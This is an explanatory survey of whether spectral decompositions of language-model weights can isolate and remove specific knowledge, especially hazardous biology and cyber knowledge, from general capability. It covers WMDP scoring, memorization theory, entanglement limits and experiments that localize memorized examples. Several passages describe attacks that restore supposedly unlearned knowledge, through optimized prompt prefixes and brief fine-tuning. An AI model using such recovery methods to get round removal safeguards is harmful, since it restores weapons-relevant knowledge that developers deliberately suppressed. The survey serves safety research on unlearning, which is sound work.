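# Can the spectral structure of a model's weights separate general capability from specific knowledge that could be removed?

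## What is being asked, and what would count as separation

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They store what they learn in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most weights are arranged in rectangular tables, or matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another as text passes through the network. The same billions of unlabeled numbers hold English grammar, the capital of France, long passages from published books and, in many models, a fair amount of virology.

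Developers would like to remove some of a model's knowledge, above all knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Linear algebra offers several ways to split a weight matrix into components and rank them by size or influence. The ranked list is called a spectrum. If general capability sat at one end of the spectrum and specific knowledge at the other, a developer could perhaps remove the hazardous knowledge by deleting components at that end, while keeping the general capability.

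Interest in the idea grew in October 2025, after *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reported that deleting the low end of one such spectrum largely stops a model from reciting memorized text while its logical reasoning survives. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the researchers' company, Goodfire, connects the result to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's wish to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core". Suppressing memorized text in bulk, removing one chosen subject, and making a removal last are three different tasks. Discussions of the idea tend to treat them as one, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

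### Splitting a matrix into ranked pieces

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece does a single job: it measures how much of one pattern the input contains, multiplies that by a number (the singular value) and outputs the result as one fixed pattern. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

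The larger piece responds to the input pattern (1, 1) and has singular value 4. The smaller piece responds to (1, −1) and has singular value 2. The full matrix therefore turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (2, −2). Dropping the smaller piece leaves only the matrix of 2s, which still turns (1, 1) into exactly (4, 4) but turns (1, −1) into (0, 0). This is a small example of the hoped-for result, removing one function without changing the other.

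The same example shows how truncation can go wrong. The input (1, 0) is an even mix of the two patterns. The full matrix turns it into (3, 1), and the truncated one turns it into (2, 2). But the truncated matrix also turns (0, 1) into (2, 2), so the two inputs now give the same output. If (1, 0) stood for a dangerous question and (0, 1) for a harmless one, the cut would have damaged both without cleanly removing either. Researchers call this problem entanglement, meaning that the material to forget and the material to keep rely on the same directions in the model.

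A real weight matrix has thousands of singular values. Often a few account for most of the matrix (low-rank structure), and engineers use this to compress models. But singular values describe only the matrix, not the inputs it receives. Suppose that 99 inputs in 100 are (1, −1). Then the *small* piece produces the output for nearly all inputs, and removing it wrecks the model. Ranking components by what they matter for therefore requires data.

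### Curvature and Fisher information

Curvature depends on data as well as the weights. It measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. The loss is the quantity training minimizes, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A small change to the weights makes predictions much worse in a steep direction but barely affects them in a flat one.

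The usual estimate of curvature is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each direction in weight space:

$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input from a data sample, and y for an output the model generates. Because the model generates y, the data needs no labels. The gradient ∇ measures how the log-probability of y changes with each weight, and the formula averages the products of these changes over the sample. The eigenvectors of F are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them.

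A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 17 million entries, so its Fisher matrix F has about 280 trillion. An approximation called K-FAC builds F from two small matrices, one describing the activations that enter a layer and one describing the gradients on its output side. In the toy case, where 99 of every 100 inputs are (1, −1) and the rest are (1, 1), the activation matrix has eigenvalue 1.98 for (1, −1) and 0.02 for (1, 1). If the gradients are equally strong in every direction, curvature is 99 times as high along (1, −1) as along (1, 1), which reverses the order given by the singular values.

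Earlier work found that memorized examples have *sharp* curvature, because the model has the exact answer without a general rule behind it and a small change breaks the recall. Merullo and colleagues associate memorization with *flat* directions. Both can be true, because the earlier work looked at one example at a time, while Merullo and colleagues average over a dataset. Averaging favors directions that many examples share, so a direction that is sharp for only a few examples can look flat. For instance, a direction with curvature 100 for one example in 100,000 and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.001. A direction with curvature 1 for every example has an average of 1, which is a thousand times higher.

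A flat direction is therefore one that few examples *in that sample* use. If the sample were filled with virology papers, the directions that virology relies on should rank higher. The order from general to specific depends on both the model and the data chosen for averaging.

### Four meanings of "spectral"

Researchers use "spectral" to describe several things, including singular values, curvature eigenvalues and two kinds of frequency. The two kinds of frequency have less in common with the rest than readers might expect from the shared term.

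Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Scale Barrier*, apply the discrete cosine transform, the mathematics behind JPEG compression, directly to weights. They stack a network's matrices into a three-dimensional block (layer, input, output) and treat it rather like an image. They identify the low-frequency components, in which weights change slowly from each index to the next, as the carrier of general, task-independent knowledge. However, neighboring neurons, unlike neighboring pixels, need not be related. Renumbering the neurons can turn a row of weights 5, 5, 1, 1 (slow variation) into 5, 1, 5, 1 (fast variation) without changing what the network computes. Shen and colleagues concede that weights lack the fixed spatial meaning of images, but argue that training still leaves strong correlations between neurons, which show up as energy at low frequencies.

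The remaining sense of "spectral" describes the function a network computes rather than its weights, and refers to how rapidly the output varies as the input changes. "Spectral bias" uses the word in this sense, and means the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions of the input before rapidly varying ones. Nothing in this spectrum can be deleted until someone shows which weights produce the rapidly varying part.

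| Spectrum | What it ranks | Depends on data? | Changes if neurons swap places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | Rank-one pieces of a matrix, by size | No | No |
| Curvature eigenvalues | Directions in weight space, by effect on the loss | Yes | No |
| Weight-space frequency | Wave patterns across an array of weights | No | Yes |
| Frequency of the learned function | Wave patterns in the output as the input varies | Yes, on the inputs | No |

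Applying a result about one row to another requires an argument. "Low frequency" and "large singular value" may describe similar parts of some networks, but this has to be checked in each case.

### From a memorized page to a skill

What a model has learned ranges from specific to general. Verbatim text is the most specific. Goodfire notes that Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book when given only the opening chapter heading. A single fact, such as "Paris is the capital of France", is more general because the model can use it in any wording, but it helps with few other questions. A field such as virology is broader, with thousands of facts and methods that depend on one another and on neighboring fields. Reasoning skills, such as applying a rule stated in the prompt, are the most general because they apply to any subject.

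In the strict sense, a model has memorized a training example when it produces the correct output and could not have done so from patterns shared with other examples. This definition fits the Harry Potter text well and doesn't fit the reasoning skill at all, but it is less clear whether it fits the cases in between.

Hazardous knowledge ranges from expert science to weapons instructions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general biology, which is safe and worth keeping, and the highest is weapons instructions, which everyone wants removed. The middle level includes expert virology and techniques such as reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses in the laboratory). The paper proposes removing this middle level to take away the foundations of the weapons knowledge. But the middle level is also ordinary science; research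 on viral vectors, for example, supports gene therapy. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) gives the example of a question about Botox for migraine, which involves both routine medicine and a potential weapon.

In cybersecurity, much of the hazard is skill more than knowledge. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions in the first version of WMDP, 1,090 involve reviewing assembly code, reviewing functions or dissecting network packets. Any programming assistant needs to be able to read code. A dangerous subject therefore probably spans the whole range from specific to general, with strain names near the memorized end, protocols in the middle, and troubleshooting and code reading well toward the general end. A single cut through that range would remove only part of the subject. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss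 of general ability.

### How researchers keep score

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behavior. Researchers work with a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, use the term "retain model" for one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. If an unlearned model behaved just like the retain model, there would be little doubt that the unlearning had worked. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that retraining a large model for every deletion is infeasible, so most researchers use proxy scores instead.

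Perplexity is the proxy for general command of language. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 19 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 19 tokens. Lower is better. The 7-billion-parameter model that Merullo and colleagues edited scores 19.04 on ordinary held-out text before any edit. Because perplexity is an average, it hides narrow damage. If an edit halved the probability of the right token at one position in every hundred, perplexity would rise only from 19.04 to about 19.17. That change would be easy to miss, even if those positions held all the chemistry in the sample.

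MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, is the standard check for collateral damage, meaning lost ability on material that the model should have kept. Its overall score can hide large losses in individual subjects. When Li and colleagues applied an early unlearning method of theirs to the model Zephyr-7B, its MMLU score slipped only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, even though its scores in virology and computer security, two of the 57 subjects, dropped greatly. If all subjects counted equally, two of them falling to pure guesswork would lower the average by only about 1.2 points. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) handles this better by reporting the 53 subjects farthest from its target separately from high-school and college biology.

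To measure forgetting, most papers on hazardous knowledge use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version has 3,668 four-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) counts as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The questions cover precursors to weapons knowledge and closely related topics, but leave out the sensitive material itself. There is decent evidence that the proxy tracks knowledge of that material. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

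Random guessing on four-choice questions scores 25 percent, and papers tend to treat a fall to about that level as success. Such a fall shows that the model no longer gives useful answers to questions in that format, but it is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

One reason is that a model that knew no virology but had ordinary test-taking habits could score well above 25 percent on this test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions. A model that scores only 25 percent may therefore have lost its ability to make sense of the questions, as well as or instead of its knowledge of biology. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273.

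The cybersecurity questions have a similar problem. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people checked 128 of them and found that 20 tested nothing dangerous. If the dangerous knowledge were removed perfectly, the model in that experiment, Gemma 2 9B, would still score about 30 percent. The forget set also matches the test poorly. *SHRED* (2026) reports that only 46.1 percent of the correct cybersecurity answers shared even one longer keyword with the forget set. In biology the figure was 92.9 percent, though many matches were accidental. A method that reaches chance on such questions has presumably removed more than the forget set contained.

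The score also depends on how the model's answer is read. Feng and colleagues attacked an unlearned model by putting an optimized string of tokens in front of each biology question. The model scored 53.9 percent when judged by the letter (A to D) it favored, almost a full recovery, but 26.3 percent when judged by the text of the answer. They also recount an earlier experiment in which an unlearned model's score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9 to 62.4 percent after fine-tuning (a short further round of training) on just five samples from the retain set. The original model had scored 64.4 percent. Five samples could hardly have taught it that much biology. More likely, the knowledge had been there throughout and the 29.9 percent measured only whether the model would use it.

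### What separation requires

The spectrum of a model's weights can help remove hazardous knowledge only if that knowledge lies in different components from everything worth keeping, someone can identify those components, and the deletion lasts.

Whether the target knowledge can be separated depends on the model and on the chosen spectrum. In the toy matrix, SVD can separate (1, 1) from (1, −1) but not (1, 0) from (0, 1). In a real model, entanglement would appear as a steady tradeoff, in which every bit of forgetting also reduces the ability meant to be retained. Even that would be evidence only against the chosen spectrum, since another way of splitting the weights might work better.

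Targeted removal requires identifying specific knowledge, while bulk suppression does not. A spectrum sorts components of the weights by size, curvature or frequency, not by subject, so the flat end of a curvature ranking may well contain knowledge of virology along with minor poets, rare languages and the chief executives of small companies. Cutting off that whole end is an option if the goal is only to reduce memorization. Removing virology while keeping the rest takes more information, normally a forget set, and it is then fair to ask how much the spectrum contributes to the separation.

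On whether removal lasts, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, draw an important distinction between removing information and making it harder to reach. In their test, an attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the supposedly removed facts, then checks its accuracy on other facts that can't be guessed from the first set. For information from the original training, this recovered 88 percent of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. The second set must not be guessable from the first because fine-tuning can also teach the model new things, so a careless test can fail an unlearning method that worked. Feng and colleagues trained a model on questions about some invented authors, and its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors it had not been trained on, apparently because the questions shared patterns that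 gave away the answers.

A model can relearn virology after any deletion if it is trained on enough virology. A reasonable standard is that relearning should take about as much training as teaching a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built close approximations of such a model by training from scratch on data without the relevant biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, while safeguards added after training have struggled to hold for more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. How close a deletion must come to the relearning standard depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them private can control who fine-tunes the model and on what, but anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

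## What theory predicts about shared and private directions

There are theoretical reasons to expect general ability and specific knowledge to lie in different directions of weight space, but also to expect some loss from separating them. Most of the arguments come from small or idealized models, so their relevance to a large language model depends largely on whether their assumptions hold there.

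### Smooth functions come first

One argument starts from the order in which networks learn. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a small network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, the slowest with 5 cycles and the fastest with 50. The network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. This is partly because a network needs large weights to make its output change quickly, and training enlarges the weights only gradually.

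A pattern that many examples share tends to be smooth. To fit a wrongly labeled photograph among correctly labeled neighbors, the network's output must change sharply and then change back, which requires high frequencies. If networks learn the smooth part first, the memorized part might be added later and be removable.

The usual mathematical account uses the "neural tangent kernel", which treats a network's response to small weight changes as fixed throughout training. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), this explains spectral bias for some architectures and in certain situations. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) points out that a fixed kernel gives little guidance on how to modify a network of finite width.

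The link between memorization and high frequencies is also loose. In *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs* (2020), Zhang, Xiong and Wu shuffled 10 percent of the labels in several image datasets and trained classifiers for 1,000 passes through the data. They tracked how rapidly the outputs varied along short lines through the training images. The share of high frequencies rose while the networks memorized the wrong labels, as spectral bias would suggest, but later fell even though the wrong labels stayed memorized.

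To find out why, Zhang and Xiong's team built a toy problem with two lines of points in three-dimensional space and one mislabeled point. Along the line with the mislabeled point, the output kept gaining high frequencies to fit that point, while away from the training data it became flatter. A network can store an exception as a narrow spike in a function that is getting smoother nearly everywhere else, so the overall share of high frequencies is a poor measure of how much the network has memorized.

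High frequencies contribute to general ability as well as to exceptions. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) gradually blended pairs of photographs and recorded how classifiers' outputs changed. The outputs of more accurate classifiers varied less between two images of the same class and more between images of different classes. A sharp boundary between cats and dogs, for example, is part of general ability, and smoothing away all rapid variation would blur it.

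Even if memorization and high frequency matched perfectly, it would still be unclear which weights to delete. For example, a toy network could have one input, x, between 0 and 1, and three ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero up to a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line.

$$f(x)=100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.49)-200\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.50)+100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.51)$$

The output is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike around x = 0.5, where it reaches 1. This is about as local as a memorized exception can be, yet no single neuron contains it. Each of the three neurons contributes a ramp that continues to x = 1, and the ramps cancel beyond 0.51. Deleting the third neuron leaves the peak of the spike unchanged but lowers the output at x = 1 from 0 to −49, so the deletion damages much of the range without removing the memorized point.

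Rahaman and colleagues did find one connection between frequencies and weights. When they shifted all the weights of a trained network by small random amounts, the high frequencies deteriorated first. They infer that high frequencies require many weights to be finely tuned to one another, which is also true of the toy network. But random damage affects all fine detail alike, including class boundaries, and doesn't show where a particular detail is. Methods that apply a frequency transform to the weights must also assume that smooth functions come from smoothly varying weights.

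### Averages dilute what few examples use

A second argument deals with weights directly. Because the Fisher information is an average over examples, so is the curvature along any direction u:

$$u^{\top}Fu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u^{\top}F_i\,u$$

Here N is the number of examples and F_i is the Fisher information computed on example i alone. Merullo and colleagues use this to explain why flat directions should hold memorized text. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) turn it into a testable prediction that directions encoding general features should line up across examples and add together, while a direction that serves a single memorized example should shrink by a factor of about N.

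Averaged over 1,000 examples, a shared direction with curvature 1 on every example has curvature 1, while a private direction with curvature 50 on one example and 0 on the rest has curvature 0.05. Averaging therefore dilutes private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel, which is less accurate because each term in the sum is an average of squares and can't be negative.

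If 40 of the 1,000 examples use the private direction, each with curvature 50, its average is 2 and it ranks above the shared direction. The two are level at 20 examples. The direction for a software license that appears on 40 pages of the sample might therefore be classed as "general", even though the model has learned nothing from it except the license. It is just as easy to rank a general direction too low. The direction for a sound method of reasoning that only three examples use, with curvature 10 on each, averages 0.03 and ranks below the direction for the one memorized example.

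A direction's rank therefore reflects how often and how strongly the sample uses it, not its topic or hazard. If someone drops those 40 examples from the sample, the direction's value falls from 2 to zero, although no weight has changed. This suggests that the method could target virology by computing the Fisher information on text that contains none. Directions that only virology uses would then rank last, but so would directions used only by other subjects missing from the sample.

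The averaging argument predicts that rare facts should be lost first. Merullo and colleagues found roughly this when they deleted the flat directions of a language model. Its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent relative to the unedited model, while its accuracy on common relations, such as the largest city in a country, barely changed.

Bernstein and colleagues use another measure, the participation ratio, that would distinguish some of these cases. It estimates the fraction of examples that contribute to a direction. In the arithmetic above, it is 1 for the shared direction, 0.04 for the direction used by 40 examples and 0.001 for the direction used by one. In their image classifiers, memorized pictures of pure noise contributed mostly to the bottom of the spectrum, as predicted, but memorized ordinary photographs with wrong labels contributed in the same proportion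 from top to bottom. The network presumably still processes a mislabeled photograph of a frog with the features it uses for all photographs. A dangerous laboratory protocol is ordinary prose about mostly ordinary chemistry, so it is probably more like the mislabeled photograph than the noise.

The averaging argument also assumes that private directions differ from one another. Suppose that each of the 1,000 examples has its own private direction with curvature 50, and that all of these lean toward one common direction, with an overlap (the cosine of the angle) of 0.2. Each example then adds a curvature of 50 × 0.2² = 2 along the common direction, so the average there is also 2. Whatever the memorized examples have in common would therefore rank as general. If a model has some shared machinery for reciting text, that machinery might sit near the top of the spectrum while the individual texts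 sit near the bottom.

How well can a cut do when everything else is favorable? Bernstein and colleagues worked out a linear model that is simple enough to solve. Each input has r informative features and d "barcode" features, random numbers that identify the example but have no bearing on the right answer. Some training labels are wrong. A regression fitted to n examples uses the barcodes to reproduce part of the errors, since in a finite dataset some barcodes happen to correlate with them. Deleting the barcode weights afterward lowers the expected squared error on new data by

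$$\Delta R=\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}$$

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 400 barcode features, the gain is about 0.68σ². With 100,000 examples it is only 0.004σ², because the regression has hardly used the barcodes. Deletion in this model is pure gain, as long as someone knows which features are the barcodes.

A spectral edit has to determine that from the data by ranking directions. Every barcode feature has a variance of 1, and the ranking separates an informative feature from them only if its variance exceeds $1+\sqrt{d/(n-r)}$, or about 1.64 in the first case. A feature with a variance of 1.5 is stronger than any barcode feature, but the ranking still mixes it with them, so a cut removes some of both. It is best to cut nothing when few labels are wrong and to cut partway when many are. Specialist knowledge is likely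 to fall below the variance threshold in any broad sample of text, so a cut meant to remove noise could easily remove it too.

Bernstein and colleagues distinguish what they call "de-memorization" from unlearning, because it gives no control over which examples the network forgets.

### What rare examples are worth

Even a cut that removed memorized detail and nothing else might make the model worse. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how far a learning algorithm memorizes the label of example i by comparing training with and without it:

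$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid\text{trained with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid\text{trained without } i]$$

If a classifier labels a photograph correctly in 95 percent of training runs that include it and 15 percent of those that don't, the score is 0.8.

Feldman then models the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as particular species of bird seen from particular angles. Most are rare, and some appear in the training data exactly once. Memorizing that single example helps if it comes from a rare but real subpopulation, because similar cases will appear later, but it is useless if the example is an outlier. One example isn't enough to tell which it is, so an algorithm has to memorize the outliers too if it is to memorize the useful examples.

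The theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{best possible error}+\tau\times(\text{expected number of single examples the model gets wrong})$$

The factor τ depends only on the size of the dataset and the spread of frequencies. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). In this case τ is about 0.47 divided by 50,000, and about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15 percent, and an algorithm that doesn't fit these lone examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

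Real data supports the theory, though the effect on average accuracy is modest. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated memorization scores by training thousands of models on random subsets of standard image datasets. In ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 32 percent of the training images scored 0.3 or higher. Training without them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. The effect was concentrated in particular test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images on which accuracy depended substantially on a memorized training image, and 1,298 of these depended on only one.

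Those results concern labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) shows that for some tasks, any nearly optimal algorithm must also store a large share of the irrelevant details of its training data. In one task, each category fixes a few of an input's bits and leaves the rest random. If inputs have 1,000 bits and a category fixes 32 of them, a learner that has seen one example can't tell those 32 from the 968 random ones, so it has to keep nearly everything. A second example differs from the first on about half of the random bits, and the learner can discard those. After ten examples, only about two random bits remain.

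Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, prove that this kind of decline occurs more widely. When a model must recognize points from one bell-shaped cluster in d dimensions, the excess information it has to store falls roughly as d/n, where n is the number of examples. They conclude that, for this problem, only more data can reduce memorization without reducing accuracy.

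Whether knowledge counts as memorized thus depends partly on how many examples of it the model has seen. A model trained on a handful of virology papers would have to store them more or less whole, but one trained on tens of thousands could learn their common patterns. The hazardous parts of a well-documented field may therefore not be at the memorized end.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. Brown and colleagues assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also considers it unclear whether the results carry over to typical datasets. If subpopulations interact, forgetting could do more harm than the theorems suggest. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025)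 argues that memorized rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them. If so, deleting one feature would also hurt performance on other kinds of examples.

The long-tail argument is often a better objection to bulk deletion than to targeted removal. Deleting the whole tail sacrifices rare cases in every subject, though someone who wants a small "cognitive core" may accept that and let the model look facts up instead. In Feldman's basic model, forgetting one rare group lowers accuracy only on that group, which is the intended result when removing virology. But this depends on the groups being unrelated, and virology shares a great deal with immunology, genetics and vaccine research.

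### The cost of overlap

In *SCOPE*, Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate the harm from such sharing in a simplified setting. They study classifiers that turn each input into a list of features, z, and score each class by a weighted sum of those features. The operator wants the classifier to forget some classes and retain the others, and may apply one linear map to the features, the same for every input.

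The theorem, which they call the entanglement frontier, makes two assumptions. Within each class, the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with a different mean for each class but the same covariance for all. And across the retained inputs, the features have the same average squared size in every direction and are uncorrelated. Forgetting is complete when no linear classifier can tell the forgotten classes from one another better than chance, which requires erasing every direction along which their means differ. The cost is the average squared change in the scores of the retained classes, added up over those classes. The lowest cost that any such map can achieve is

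$$\text{minimum cost}=\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i\;\rho_i$$

The angles θ_i measure how closely the directions to erase line up with the directions that the retained scores depend on, and ρ_i measures how strongly the scores depend on each of those directions. Erasure leaves the retained scores unchanged only if the two sets of directions are at right angles.

For example, suppose we erase the direction (1, 0) and a retained score reads the features along (0.6, 0.8), so the overlap is 0.6. For an input with features z₁ and z₂, the score is 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, and erasure leaves 0.8z₂. The squared length of the readout direction falls from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36 percent. Increasing the weight on z₂ can't make up for this, because z₂ contains no information about z₁. The loss equals the square of the overlap, so slight entanglement does little damage. An overlap of 0.1 removes 1 percent of the squared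 length, while an overlap of 0.9 removes 81 percent.

The second assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Cai and colleagues extend the theorem to retained features of unequal size. They rescale the features first, so the overlap depends on the retained data as well as on the model. Predictions from the geometry alone also closely matched the measured damage on five benchmarks of objects, faces and voices, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.93 and 1.00.

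Two other restrictions matter more for hazardous knowledge. The theorem applies only when there are at least two classes to forget, because forgetting here means making those classes indistinguishable from one another. If virology were a single class, the minimum damage would be zero by definition, whether or not the model could still recognize virology. The theorem also covers only edits that amount to a fixed linear map on the final features. Deleting input directions from a classifier's last weight matrix qualifies, but deleting them from a middle layer usually doesn't, because the nonlinear steps that follow make the effect on the final features vary with the input. For a language model edited in its middle layers, the formula is a useful guide to how much damage overlap might cause, but it isn't a proven lower limit.

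Similar tradeoffs appear in other settings. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) considers weight updates along singular directions. Where the gradients for forgetting and retaining conflict strongly, any sufficiently small step that improves one makes the other worse. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that an image generator can't both perfectly erase a concept and perfectly preserve neighboring concepts entangled with it. The minimum damage to those neighbors shrinks proportionally as the erasure becomes less complete. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much useful information a representation can retain once it contains no trace of the erased concept.

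An operator can also choose to leave the entangled part alone. *EASE* (2026) sets a threshold on the overlap between forget and retain directions and erases only what falls below it. With a threshold of 0.6, the edit removes at most 36 percent of the energy of any retained direction. A higher threshold makes the forgetting more complete but weakens that guarantee. In a subject such as virology, the techniques and troubleshooting skills that matter most might also be the most entangled, so the edit could leave them in place.

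Cai and colleagues found a way around their own limit, which is to let the erasure depend on the input. They replace the fixed map with

$$M(z)=z-g(z)\,Pz$$

where P picks out the directions to erase and g is a gate between 0 (leave the input alone) and 1 (erase fully). If the gate were 1 for every input from a forgotten class and 0 for every other input, forgetting would be complete and the retained classes would lose nothing. Mistakes bring some of the cost back. For a gate that is either fully on or fully off, the bound on the cost grows with the square root of the fraction of retained inputs that it catches by mistake, so reducing false alarms to a quarter halves the bound. When Cai and colleagues tested a softer gate on 20 forgotten classes, its average strength on retained inputs never exceeded 8.9 percent. In the most entangled case, adding the gate recovered up to 32.7 percentage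 points of accuracy on the retained classes, compared with applying the same erasure to every input.

The gate compares the original model's scores for the forgotten and retained classes, so the original weights have to stay in place and the model must still recognize the material it is supposed to have forgotten. This may suit a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, where the gate acts much like a filter. It offers little protection once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can run the model without the gate.

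## Experiments that locate memorized examples

Researchers can't easily tell whether a removal has worked unless they know what the model had memorized. Some therefore choose what the model will memorize. They give random wrong labels to some training photographs, or insert sentences that appear nowhere else in the training data, and train the model until it reproduces those labels or sentences. No general rule predicts a random label, so a model that reproduces one must have memorized it. The researchers can then search for the weights involved, delete them and check what else the model loses.

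### Mislabeled images and small groups of neurons

Several early studies of image classifiers concluded that memorization happens in the last few layers. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three image datasets after giving 10 percent of the training images a random wrong label. None of its three tests singled out the last layers.

One test compared gradients, the weight changes that would most quickly reduce the loss on a group of examples. The mislabeled images made up a tenth of the data but contributed about as much gradient as all the others together, and no layer stood out. The gradients of the two groups also pointed in nearly opposite directions while the network was learning the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that memorizing wrong labels works against learning the right ones. But some of this opposition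 is just arithmetic, because the two gradients have to roughly cancel when their total is small, whatever they encode.

In another test, the researchers replaced one layer's weights with that layer's weights from earlier in training. Before the 30th pass through the data, the network gave fewer than 20 percent of the mislabeled images their planted labels. Even so, rewinding a single layer to a point before then usually did little harm. The layers that mattered most differed between network designs.

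The last test is the most informative. They reset one layer to its untrained state, froze the rest and retrained that layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabeled images their planted labels, although the retrained layer had never seen those images. The other layers must have held enough information to reproduce the labels. (A layer that fails this test proves little, because the retraining may simply have found a different solution.)

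Maini's team then tested individual neurons, counting each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled images, they switched off the most important neurons one at a time until the network's prediction changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. In both groups, the neurons were scattered over many layers.

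Five is the number of neurons that need to be switched off to break the recall, but many more may take part in it. If a photograph of a frog has the planted label "truck", that label conflicts with everything the network has learned about frogs, and switching off the few neurons that decide between the two labels may be enough to bring "frog" back. Much more of the network supports the label of a correctly labeled frog.

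Something similar happens in a much larger model, the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that made it reproduce pictures from its training data. They switched off neurons whose activity on such a prompt was far outside the normal range, then switched them back on one by one to see which mattered. Often only a few neurons, or even one, had to stay off to prevent the copying. A single neuron can hardly contain a detailed picture, and they explain that these neurons trigger copying that other parts of the network carry out. Presumably most of the stored picture is still there after the edit.

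Maini and colleagues also tried choosing in advance where memorized examples would be stored. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps some neurons active throughout training to learn general features. It also assigns each example a small group of neurons that are active only when the model trains on that example. After training, they switch off all the example-specific neurons. The table gives accuracy before and after this step. For mislabeled images, the planted label counts as correct.

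| Dataset | Mislabeled training images | Correctly labeled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

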